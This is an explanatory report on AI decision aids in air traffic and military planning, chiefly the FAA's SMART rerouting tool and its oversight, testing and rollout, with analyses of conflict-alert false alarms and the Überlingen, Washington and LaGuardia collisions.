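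Experiments on automation bias, and the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, give good reason to expect some overreliance. But crews who rely too much on the software could still do better than they did without it. If the DASH-3 scores carried over to real operations, a battle manager who approved the best tool's plans without reading them would have a workable plan 97 percent of the time, twice as often as one working alone. How reassuring this is depends on how bad the failures are. A person's unworkable plan may simply be incomplete, which someone will notice before the aircraft leave, while one wrong assumption in a convincing plan may go unnoticed until the aircraft reach the target.

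The Air Force Research Laboratory probably has some of the missing data. Henley reports that its 711th Human Performance Wing collected information on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH-2. The public conclusion was that AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process", but it included no workload scores. After the July 2026 trial, Frost said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but also gave no figures.

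Workload could rise even if each plan takes less effort. Sochia's team went from one tasking an hour to five or six, and each one still required a decision. If the Air Force uses the time saved to give battle managers more targets, they may be more tired by the end of the hour and have less time to check each plan.

Most of the evidence on trust comes from participants' comments. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen started DASH-3 as a sceptic but came to find the software useful and easy to use. She said some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation, and that this increased her trust. Her trust seems well placed if she kept correcting the remaining 20 percent. A busier colleague who trusted the same draft enough to send it out unchanged would be over-relying on it. A questionnaire that measured only their level of trust would not show this difference.

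Some people trust such tools too little. In a DARPA test described by The War Zone, a pilot was convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could help. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Training could include examples of the tool's typical mistakes, so that a battle manager learns, for example, to check the weather before approving an infrared weapon.

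### Thunderforge and the Maven Smart System

Battle managers decide within minutes, but staff at the US military's regional commands may work on a plan for days or weeks. Thunderforge, the Defense Innovation Unit's language-model prototype, is meant for the regional staff.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises a 36 percent cut in planning time and refers to results from Thunderforge at the Pacific and European commands. That figure seems to come from tests of mission analysis, the early stage in which a staff works out what its orders require.

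This gain is much smaller than the DASH figures, but it is plausible when people still do much of the work themselves. Scale AI develops Thunderforge, so it has an interest in a good result. The advertisement doesn't say how many planners took part or how many errors their work contained. It promises advice on "critical risks to manage" but doesn't name any safeguards.

Staff with several days have time to recalculate a tanker's fuel or ask an airfield how many parking spaces it has, but they also have far more to check. Anyone evaluating Thunderforge could plant a few known errors in a deployment plan and count how many the staff find with and without the software.

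The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by analyzing drone video. It shows intelligence and the positions of forces on one display and helps staff identify targets and decide how to deal with them. The Pentagon is now extending it to many other kinds of staff work.

Maven's planning role therefore overlaps with the second of the DASH decisions, matching a weapon to a target. When it ranks targets or weapons, it is also hard to classify under Directive 3000.09. There seems to be no public evaluation of how often its planning suggestions are wrong or how often its users notice the errors.

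## Putting an aid into service: the FAA's SMART system

The FAA began using SMART, its congestion forecaster, on live traffic while the Air Force's planning tools were still in trials. SMART went into service 13 weeks after the FAA awarded the contract, and the agency extended it nationwide about seven weeks later. Anyone introducing a planning aid has to decide where to use it first, how to judge it, whom to train, who may reject its output and what would justify wider use. The FAA has publicly explained who may reject SMART's output but has published much less about how it tests the tool or decides to expand its use.

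### From contract to national use

Guisbond (2026) reported in April that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the project personally and that three companies were competing for it. By late May, each had built a simulated copy of US airspace, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). The FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, the maker of Flyways, in June.

The 12-year, $875 million contract also covers a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). The FAA intends FMDS to become the main system at its national command centre. It will use flight plans, airline schedules and live positions to estimate demand and capacity, and managers will use the estimates to adjust flight schedules and routes. SMART is an enhancement within FMDS that uses the same data to prevent congestion before aircraft depart.

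| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | FAA awards the contract for FMDS and SMART |
| 21 September | FAA starts using SMART for flights at Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask for a pause |
| 19 October | Lawmakers' deadline for a reply |
| 10 November | FAA announces expansion to all 22 en route centres |
| 20 December | End of a 90-day evaluation, if it began on the day of first use |

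The first stage covered Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "We slow roll this" and predicted a gradual improvement by the following summer (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). Bedford said the FAA had already begun making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the command centre.

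The national expansion may be smaller than it sounds. Recommendations still start with one group of specialists in Washington, and the FAA could be sending some centres only a few a week. It doesn't appear to have published how many any centre receives.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose that at noon, SMART uses its roughly 200 data streams to forecast that thunderstorms will push 24 flights through one sector between 5:00 and 5:15. The sector's controllers can handle only 16 in that time, so SMART recommends sending ten flights around the north side of the storms.

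The recommendation goes from the FAA's specialists in Washington to the national command centre and then to local managers, who accept or decline it. If they accept, the ten flights take the northern route and controllers separate them from other traffic as usual.

The FAA has described this chain but not what staff check at each step. The table shows what each group is well placed to notice.

| Who reviews it | Error they could catch | Error they could easily miss |
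|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington | A frozen weather feed, or a route that makes no sense | A local problem that isn't in the data |
| National command centre | A reroute that relieves one centre and overloads another | A wrong forecast that its own displays repeat |
| Local managers | Too few controllers on the northern route, or a military exercise there | An overload two centres further on |
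| Controller | Two aircraft on course to lose separation | Too many flights heading for the sector, until they are close |

The reviewers' checks are not independent if they all use the same forecast. If the storms move north faster than predicted, every reviewer may approve a route that leads into the storms. FMDS could make this worse, because once it is the command centre's main system, staff there may be checking SMART's recommendations against the same data that produced them.

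The chain is also better at stopping bad recommendations than at finding missing ones. If SMART fails to forecast the overload at 5:00, nobody in Washington has a recommendation to review. A local manager may still foresee the problem, but is less likely to look for it after months of SMART usually finding such problems first.

The reviewers' workload could grow quickly. The FAA says SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, or 3.6 a day. If each of the 22 centres rerouted as many, the total would be about 80 a day. If local managers accepted only a third of the recommendations, as Alaska Airlines' dispatchers did with Flyways, and each recommendation covered one flight, the Washington specialists would have to check about 250 a day, or one every six minutes around the clock. A recommendation can cover several flights, which would reduce the number, but storms would concentrate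 the work in a few afternoons.

### Who can say no

BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports the FAA's position that controllers "retain final say". Ryan's more detailed *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that local managers decide on each recommendation, while controllers remain responsible for separation. These powers differ because a controller can turn or slow any aircraft in the sector, but can't return ten flights to the routes they would have taken if a manager had declined the recommendation an hour earlier.

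In a letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the lawmakers ask whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their facility's leaders have accepted it. They also ask whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system.

The FAA also leaves airlines out of its description of the chain, although a longer route may need more fuel than the flight plan allows. If the reroute comes before departure, the dispatcher can add fuel or ask for another route, but once the aircraft is full and ready to leave, adding fuel could mean removing cargo or passengers. Days before the launch, airlines still didn't know whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

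The FAA doesn't seem to have published an acceptance rate for any step, so the 180 rerouted flights could have come from 200 recommended reroutes or 2,000. As with Flyways, even a published rate wouldn't show how well managers catch errors. Someone would have to review a sample of accepted and declined recommendations and judge which decisions were right to measure that.

### What the 180 reroutes show

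The FAA reports that the 180 flights saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. These savings are a useful early sign that FAA staff could turn SMART's output into shorter flights or waits.

The two averages are plausible together, although the fuel figure is a little low. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour in cruise, or about 130 in ten minutes. Many flights at Reagan National use smaller regional jets, which burn less, and some of the saved time may have been on the ground.

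It is less clear what the FAA compared these flights with. Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route, so someone has to estimate it. If the estimate comes from SMART's own forecast, overestimating congestion will also exaggerate the saving. Ryan and Pope both reported the figures, but neither explains how the FAA calculated them.

An average over rerouted flights also leaves out the effect on other flights. Suppose ten flights each save 10 minutes by moving to a northern route, but the extra traffic there delays 30 other flights by 4 minutes each. The rerouted flights save 100 minutes in total and the others lose 120, a net loss of 20 minutes, but the FAA would still report an average saving of 10 minutes.

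Total delays wouldn't reveal a saving of 36 minutes a day. The three Washington-area airports handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings a day, so the saving would average about one second per flight, too little to distinguish from the effects of weather.

A randomised comparison could let the FAA measure delay savings without relying on SMART's own forecast. Once staff had approved a set of reroutes, the FAA could carry out half of them, chosen at random, and leave the other flights on their original routes. Suppose it split 180 approved flights into two groups of 90, and delays varied between flights with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 minutes between the groups' average delays, so a 10-minute saving would stand out. The FAA would probably need more than 180 flights, because flights in the same storm tend to have similar delays.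 It would also need to track delays to nearby flights.

None of these figures measures safety. Even if all 180 flights had stayed properly separated from other aircraft, the 3/n rule would exclude only loss-of-separation rates above about 1.7 percent. The real rate in ordinary traffic is far lower, so 180 flights could not show whether SMART had doubled it.

Sector overloads would give an earlier warning because they are more common. The FAA could count the minutes each sector spends above its planned capacity and compare sectors that received rerouted traffic with similar ones that didn't. Controllers' reports of unexpectedly heavy traffic would also help, particularly where the official capacity figure is too high.

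### Testing and training before first use

The lawmakers' letter is the most detailed public list of what the FAA might have done before the launch. The lawmakers ask whether the agency made a formal In-Service Decision, its approval of a new system for operational use, and who made it. They request the Safety Risk Management Document, which should list the possible hazards, how serious and likely they are, and what the FAA will do about them. They also ask whether officials skipped or shortened any steps to meet the September date.

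The FAA may have done all this work without publishing it. The competition between three companies probably produced test results, since each had built a simulation of the same airspace. But the lawmakers said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and Ryan and Pope note that the FAA's November announcement didn't address their questions about testing and training. The agency doesn't appear to have published a reply by early December.

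Much of the testing would be fairly easy for a tool like SMART. Testers can run a forecast of sector demand in shadow mode and compare it with the number of flights that later arrive, allowing for any restrictions that managers imposed in the meantime. Each sector provides 96 quarter-hours a day to score. These aren't independent trials, but a few months would still show how often SMART predicted overloads correctly, missed them or raised false alarms.

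The letter asks about severe weather, poor data and outages. The 50 days before the national expansion ran from late September to early November, so they missed both the summer thunderstorm season and most winter snow. The FAA could fill part of this gap by replaying data from earlier summers. Wilkinson reports an outage on the day of the launch, when a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast.

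Another dispute concerns which federal rules apply. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. According to the letter, agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its effects with an independent review, and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART is exempt because it only advises; Duffy said at the launch that the tool "won't manage airspace". The lawmakers could answer that its recommendations change where aircraft fly. The memorandum requires a written determination if the department decides that a system is not high-impact or waives any required practice, and the lawmakers asked for any such determination about SMART.

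The evidence about training is conflicting. At the launch, the FAA said it would train employees and keep testing as it added functions. But the lawmakers wrote that, according to several sources, frontline safety staff had only a few days' notice or none.

How much this matters depends on the person's job. A controller who receives three extra flights an hour may need little more than a briefing. A local manager who decides whether to accept those flights needs to know how SMART tends to fail, for example whether its forecasts become unreliable when storms form quickly. Someone who learned about the tool a few days earlier can reject its recommendations but has little basis for deciding when to.

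### The argument over the pace

The FAA has a reasonable case for moving quickly. A mistaken congestion forecast made hours ahead can't directly make two aircraft collide, and several people review each recommendation. Forecasting also suits software because a count of flights can tolerate large errors in position. Passengers lose time to delays every day, so waiting does harm too. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* quotes Bedford as saying, "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools."

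Air Space Intelligence has a record with airlines, and its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" when the company won the contract. That record also suggests that users need time to adjust. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines told NPR, in the report OPB carried, that it "took a while" to convince dispatchers that Flyways was a decision-making aid. The airline had tried the software for six months, whereas the FAA deployed SMART nationwide after 50 days.

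Buckendorf also said that the company would contribute to a "safer" airspace system. But Wilkinson reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. If so, there is no safety gain to offset any risk the tool adds, and the FAA should at least show that sectors are no more crowded than before.

The airlines supported the project in June. Chris Sununu, who leads the trade group Airlines for America, called it an "encouraging step forward" and said airlines were working closely with the FAA. In September, the airlines asked how the tool would work in practice. Those questions are compatible with their support, since an airline can want better forecasts and also want to know what happens when it disagrees with a reroute.

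The controllers' union says it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance. Its president had already described the software as a preplanning tool, so the union seems to object less to the idea than to how the FAA carried it out. Controllers know things the data may not show, such as when a sector with an official limit of 16 flights becomes difficult at 12 because their paths cross. If the union's account is right, the FAA missed a chance to find such problems before the launch.

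Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that critics also told NPR SMART won't solve the bigger problems in air traffic control. One of these is staffing. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the FAA's hiring and certification of controllers has not kept up with the growth in air travel (Chappell, 2026). SMART can forecast that a sector will be short of controllers and move flights elsewhere, but that sector will handle fewer flights until the FAA fills the jobs.

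The lawmakers were concerned partly about where SMART started, and they asked in their letter why the FAA chose the airspace where the January 2025 collision killed 67 people. Crowded, heavily restricted airspace is a demanding test for a forecaster, but it also leaves controllers little room to recover from a bad recommendation. The FAA could have run SMART there in shadow mode first and put its recommendations into effect somewhere quieter.

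Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, whose state has two of the three airports, took a position between the two sides. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 2 October Beyer had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of his worries. A week later he still helped lead the letter asking for a pause. Private briefings can evidently help, but they give other lawmakers, controllers and passengers no evidence they can check.

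The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion on day 50, so on that understanding it either cut the evaluation short or stopped treating it as a condition. But Representative Ocasio-Cortez's press release about the letter, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), quotes her as saying that the FAA planned to expand nationwide "in the following 90 days". If so, the FAA kept to its schedule. Either way, it expanded SMART before it could have 90 days of results, and it hasn't said publicly which results persuaded it.

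House Democrats have since asked the GAO to review SMART, but no review appears to be public yet. In September, GAO's *AIR TRAFFIC CONTROL SYSTEMS* (2026) found that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate or integrated schedule for its wider modernisation programme. This finding makes published milestones more valuable, though it doesn't show that SMART is unsafe.

### Criteria for expanding use

Before a planning aid moves from one region to a whole country, an outside judge would want the operator to publish:

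1. **Forecast accuracy.** For SMART, this means the share of sector overloads it predicted and the share of its warnings that were right, broken down by look-ahead time and weather. The results should include summer thunderstorms, from replayed data if necessary.
2. **Decisions at each step.** The FAA should count the recommendations that specialists, the command centre and local managers each received, changed and declined, with their reasons. Reviewers should also judge a sample of the decisions afterwards.
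3. **The effect on all flights.** Savings for rerouted flights should appear next to any delays to others, along with the method of calculation.
4. **A safety limit set in advance.** One example would be to stop expanding if sectors that receive rerouted traffic spend 10 percent more time above capacity than similar sectors. Officials who choose the limit after seeing the results can always find one that the tool passes.
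5. **Training.** Every manager who can accept a recommendation should first have practised on examples that include wrong ones.
6. **Working without the aid.** Each facility should have rehearsed a busy shift with SMART switched off.
7. **A named decision-maker.** Someone outside the project should approve each stage and publish the reasons.

The FAA could apply these criteria even after announcing national use, by letting centres act on recommendations one group at a time while the rest receive them in shadow mode. The first group should include centres with different weather and traffic, since success around Washington in autumn is weak evidence that the system will work in Texas in June. The FAA could publish acceptance rates and training records 90 days after the September launch, but it won't have live results from a summer of thunderstorms until late 2027.

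## What operators do with a flagged conflict

When a SMART reroute sends three extra aircraft into a sector, the controller there has to keep each of them apart from every other aircraft. Software flags some of the conflicts. For each one, the controller has to notice the warning, judge whether the conflict is real, choose a resolution, check that it creates no new conflict, issue it and confirm that it worked. Drone operators and military airspace staff go through the same steps, usually with more time.

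### A controller with a conflict alert

Suppose two airliners are level at 34,000 feet on crossing paths, and a conflict alert sounds 90 seconds before they would pass two miles apart.

1. The controller notices the alert. In the tower at Reagan National Airport near Washington, for example, it consists of a sound, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft and an entry in a list. The controller may be halfway through an instruction to somebody else.
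2. The controller judges whether it is real by comparing altitudes, headings and recent clearances. If one aircraft had been climbing and was about to level off at 33,000 feet, there would be nothing to fix.
3. The controller chooses a resolution. At 2,000 feet a minute, an airliner needs about 30 seconds to climb or descend 1,000 feet. In the same time, a 30-degree turn moves it only about a mile to the side, so a change of height is usually faster at short notice.
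4. The controller checks the other traffic. A third aircraft at 33,000 feet would rule out a descent and leave a climb to 35,000.
5. The controller issues the instruction by radio, starting with the callsign so that the right crew listens.
6. The controller confirms that the crew has repeated the instruction correctly, then watches the display to see that the altitude changes.

If the operator takes 15 seconds to judge the conflict and choose a response, the radio exchange takes 10 seconds, and the crew needs 5 seconds to react, the aircraft will have 1,000 feet of separation after about a minute. That leaves half a minute for delays caused by a misheard callsign or two people talking on the radio at once.

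A conflict alert alone doesn't require the controller to act. Controllers must warn a pilot when they judge that the aircraft is unsafely close to another, according to the FAA rule set out in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report on the Washington accident. The prescribed warning, called a safety alert, gives the other aircraft's position and, where feasible, advises a turn or a change of height, ending that advice with "immediately".

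### A drone operator with a refused plan

For a drone delivery, most of the work of handling a flagged conflict happens before take-off, and software can do nearly all of it. The operator's service supplier finds that the flight's declared blocks of airspace overlap another operator's, or the shared directory rejects the plan.

An overlap always breaks the planning rule, so the operator doesn't have to judge whether it is real. The directory may have refused a plan only because the supplier's list of flights was out of date, in which case the same plan may go through after a fresh check.

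Suppose the test finds an overlap. Another operator holds a block of airspace until 10:06, and a delivery drone leaving at 10:00 would enter it at 10:02. The drone could leave five minutes later, or fly 600 metres further to go around the block, which would add 30 seconds at 20 metres a second and use more of the battery. Operators may also be tempted to use smaller blocks, which might remove the overlap without any delay, even though a drone is more likely to stray outside them.

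Whichever plan the operator picks automatically goes through the same overlap test to check for new conflicts. The other company doesn't have to agree to anything. Once the directory accepts the plan, all that remains is to monitor whether the drone stays inside its blocks.

Drone delivery companies near Dallas share airspace while serving paying customers. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace there without observers watching the drones from the ground. Wing and Flytrex also exchange plans automatically. Together, these arrangements are good evidence that competitors can share airspace in daily service, but weaker evidence of how well they resolve conflicts, because the companies don't appear to have published how many plans overlapped, how long the resulting delays were or how often drones left their blocks of airspace.

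Those numbers would matter more as traffic grows. If two companies each fly ten times as many deliveries over the same area, the number of possible overlaps between their flights rises a hundredfold. An arrangement that rarely delays flights today could delay many in a few years.

People still handle the exceptions. When a high-priority flight's planned route crosses the airspace of a delivery drone already in the air, the delivery company's remote pilot has to decide whether to hold, land or carry on. The pilot may have only a minute or two for steps that software could have repeated several times before take-off.

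### A military airspace cell with two requests

An airspace cell is the part of a headquarters staff that handles airspace requests. Suppose an intelligence unit wants a drone to circle between 8,000 and 10,000 feet from 13:00 to 17:00, and an artillery battery wants to fire through the same area at 14:00. Software flags the overlap at noon.

The cell first checks whether both requests are still current and whether the shells would pass through the drone's airspace or only over it. Here they would cross the area between 7,000 and 11,000 feet, so the conflict is real.

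Raising the drone to between 12,000 and 14,000 feet would let both tasks go ahead with a slightly poorer camera picture, but it would create a new conflict with a transport route at 13,000 feet in the day's airspace order. Moving the drone five miles west would avoid both the shells and the transports, but the drone may lose sight of the road it was watching.

Software can find these options, but the choice depends on whether the road or the target matters more. The cell applies the commander's stated priorities and, if those don't settle the question, refers it to an officer with authority over both units. Unlike a civil controller, a commander can also let the battery fire through the drone's airspace and accept the risk of losing the drone.

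The cell then amends the airspace order and calls both units, since a drone crew mid-mission may not read the amendment in time. The battery should wait until the crew has acknowledged the change and the drone has moved. There seem to be no public figures for how often airspace cells get such decisions wrong, so this account relies much more on procedure than on evidence.

### Why most alerts can be wrong in a good system

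Suppose 1,000 pairs of aircraft pass through an area and ten pairs are in conflict. A detector catches 95 percent of the conflicts and raises a false alert for 5 percent of the other pairs.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No conflict | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16 percent, are real. If c is the share of pairs in conflict, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

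dc / (dc + f(1 − c))

Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 17 percent. Cutting the original detector's false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. If only one pair in 1,000 were in conflict, 2 percent of the original detector's alerts would be correct. The more conflicts planners remove in advance, the less likely an alert is to be real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds have this problem.

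The same detector is much more dependable when it gives no alert. Each of the 941 pairs without an alert has about a one in 1,900 chance of being in conflict. Controllers who have learned to dismiss alerts and trust their absence are therefore right most of the time, which makes it hard for them to notice when they are wrong.

### Do false alerts slow controllers down?

People who hear many false alarms may respond late or stop responding. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect and have found it in health care and in jobs that involve monitoring machinery. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it among controllers at US en route centres.

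One study used radar tracks from around 495 conflict alerts at five centres to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took, and whether the pair lost separation. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent between centres. An earlier conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports 497 alerts, 47 percent of them false.

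Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so they were evidently finding conflicts themselves.

The exception was conflicts that are hard to picture. Controllers depended more on the system to find these conflicts, yet were less likely to act on its alerts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no major change but could give more help with them.

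This is the best field evidence on the question, but with only five centres to compare, a modest delay could have gone undetected. Radar tracks also can't distinguish a controller who never noticed an alert from one who checked it and correctly did nothing. The result may not apply to towers, because en route controllers watch a display nearly all the time, whereas tower controllers also look out of the window and let pilots keep themselves apart by eye.

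Other studies count nuisance alerts, which correctly follow the alerting rule but give the controller no useful information. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the share at 62 percent of conflict alerts in en route centres and 44 percent in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. The NTSB cites a range of 81 to 87 percent from a 2007 study of 607 alerts that Allendoerfer led.

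These figures probably differ only because they cover different sets of alerts. The lower ones seem to cover alerts that needed no action, and the higher ones also include alerts about conflicts the controller was already fixing. In the 2007 study, controllers did nothing about 44 percent of terminal alerts, and when they did act, they had done so before the alert 67 percent of the time. Adding the alerts where they had already acted, which are 67 percent of the remaining 56 percent, brings the total to about 81 percent. The same calculation starting from 62 percent gives about 87 percent.

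Newer field data come from a much worse system. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined all 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false (99.4 percent, although the abstract gives 99.9). Controllers received less than one alert a day, so the volume is very unlikely to have overwhelmed them, but with only two correct alerts in 11 months, they had little reason to check each one. According to the full paper, the danger grows if a system uses the same sound for false conflict alerts and other alarms, because controllers may come to disregard them all.

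### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for the area. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
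|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, where a controller tries to phone Zurich and can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS points out the other aircraft to both crews |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | A conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
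| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations with separate radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years. Maintenance on the radar system had switched off the visual conflict alert, and the display did not show this. The main telephone lines were also down. In the last five minutes, the controller focused more on a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

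The Tupolev's crew received opposite instructions seven seconds apart. When the copilot said that TCAS was instructing them to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority for avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the same one, they would probably have avoided the collision. The controller had told only the Tupolev to move, and it had descended 1,110 feet by the time the paths crossed. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed above the Tupolev. TCAS had coordinated its instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other would descend.

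Once the Tupolev began to descend, the controller considered the conflict solved and turned back to the Airbus. The controller might have seen that the Boeing was descending too after watching for a few more seconds, but the display would have lagged behind the aircraft and left very little time to act.

### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet was approaching Reagan National Airport at night while an Army helicopter flew down the Potomac River below its path. About two minutes before they collided, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. An instructor on the helicopter replied that the crew had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

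The NTSB found that the tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, with the usual sound, flashing letters and list entry. The software uses three methods to detect conflicts, some based on where aircraft are heading and some on where they are now. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it, so the controller had to work out how serious the conflict was.

When the alert began, the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds later, the controller asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds after that told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, blocking most of it. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked to maintain visual separation, and the controller approved the request 15 seconds before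 the collision.

Nobody in the tower warned the jet's crew. They did get a TCAS traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but TCAS doesn't issue instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground. The conflict alert stopped seven seconds before impact and restarted only as the aircraft collided.

Controllers at the airport said that conflict alerts were common and that many involved aircraft already flying apart. An alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, though some of these were the same alert continuing. Despite these frequent alerts, the controller noticed the one for the helicopter and jet and judged it real, answering within six seconds and later recalling seeing that the helicopter was much too close. The response failed because asking whether the crew could see the jet left the aircraft on the same paths.

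The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have let either crew avoid the collision. If the controller had used those six seconds to finish the earlier exchange, spent five seconds warning the jet and waited five for its crew to react, the jet would have had ten seconds left to climb. An aircraft gains about 210 feet in that time at the climb rate in the earlier ACAS X example. A jet slowing down to land might have gained less, but it needed only a small change in altitude to avoid the collision.

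The controller had reasons for choosing the weaker response. One person was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, and asking a question takes less thought than issuing a full safety alert. Visual separation had also worked many times before. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters and aeroplanes on these routes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. None of the encounters before the accident ended in a collision, and that record can make the next encounter seem more routine than it is.

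### LaGuardia, 2026

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire engine crossing the runway. Both pilots died. This account comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), so later findings may change it.

The controller cleared the jet to land a little over two minutes before the collision. Seven emergency vehicles were heading for an aircraft on the other side of the runway. The tower's other controller was coordinating that emergency, so the first controller had taken over both radio frequencies. When the jet was about 130 feet above the ground, the first controller cleared the fire engine (Truck 1) and the vehicles behind it to cross the runway.

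LaGuardia's surface detection system, ASDE-X, tracks aircraft and vehicles and is supposed to alert the tower when two of them are about to meet on a runway. It gave no audible or visual alert. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, so the system depended on radar reflections, which kept merging and separating because the vehicles had stopped so close together. The display showed two targets instead of seven. Without a reliable track for the fire engine, the software had nothing to compare with the jet's track.

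FOD News, a trade site, says that federal regulators had pointed out this gap in tracking vehicles a year earlier.

The same system also operates red lights set into the taxiway, which did work. They came on 13 seconds before the controller gave the clearance and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, when they went out as designed. The lights depend only on detecting an aircraft approaching the runway, whereas the alert needs tracks for both the aircraft and the vehicle. The fire engine's crew therefore had a clearance to cross and a row of red lights in front of them. FAA guidance is to stop at the lights even with a clearance. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the crew kept going.

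About eight seconds after approving the runway crossing, the controller told Truck 1, a fire engine, to stop. It was moving at around 12 miles an hour and was some 400 feet from the runway, so it could have stopped easily. But the controller had just been talking to another aircraft, and a firefighter on board the fire engine recalled hearing "stop, stop, stop" without knowing who it was for. When the controller repeated the call eight seconds later, the fire engine was travelling at 29 miles an hour and had just over 100 feet left, about the distance it needed to stop.

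### When to sound an alert

An alert has to leave enough time for every step that follows it. At Überlingen, the Karlsruhe system gave more than two minutes' warning, but the audible alert in Zurich came only 32 seconds before the collision, after TCAS had begun instructing the pilots. Sounding every alert earlier would add false ones, because prediction errors grow the further ahead a system predicts.

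A designer can avoid part of this tradeoff by alerting in two stages. A silent mark could appear on the display two minutes ahead, when many conflicts will still resolve themselves, and a sound could follow only if the aircraft keep converging. The NTSB recommended something similar after the Washington accident, asking the FAA to make alerts reflect how serious a conflict is. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could do this with colours or different sounds.

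The BFU recommended that an alert keep sounding until the controller acknowledges it, which would have helped in Zurich. In a tower like Washington's, where alerts often continue after the controller has solved the problem, the sound could become another distraction. The software could stop the sound when the controller acknowledges the alert, leave the mark on the display until the aircraft are moving apart, and sound again if the conflict gets worse.

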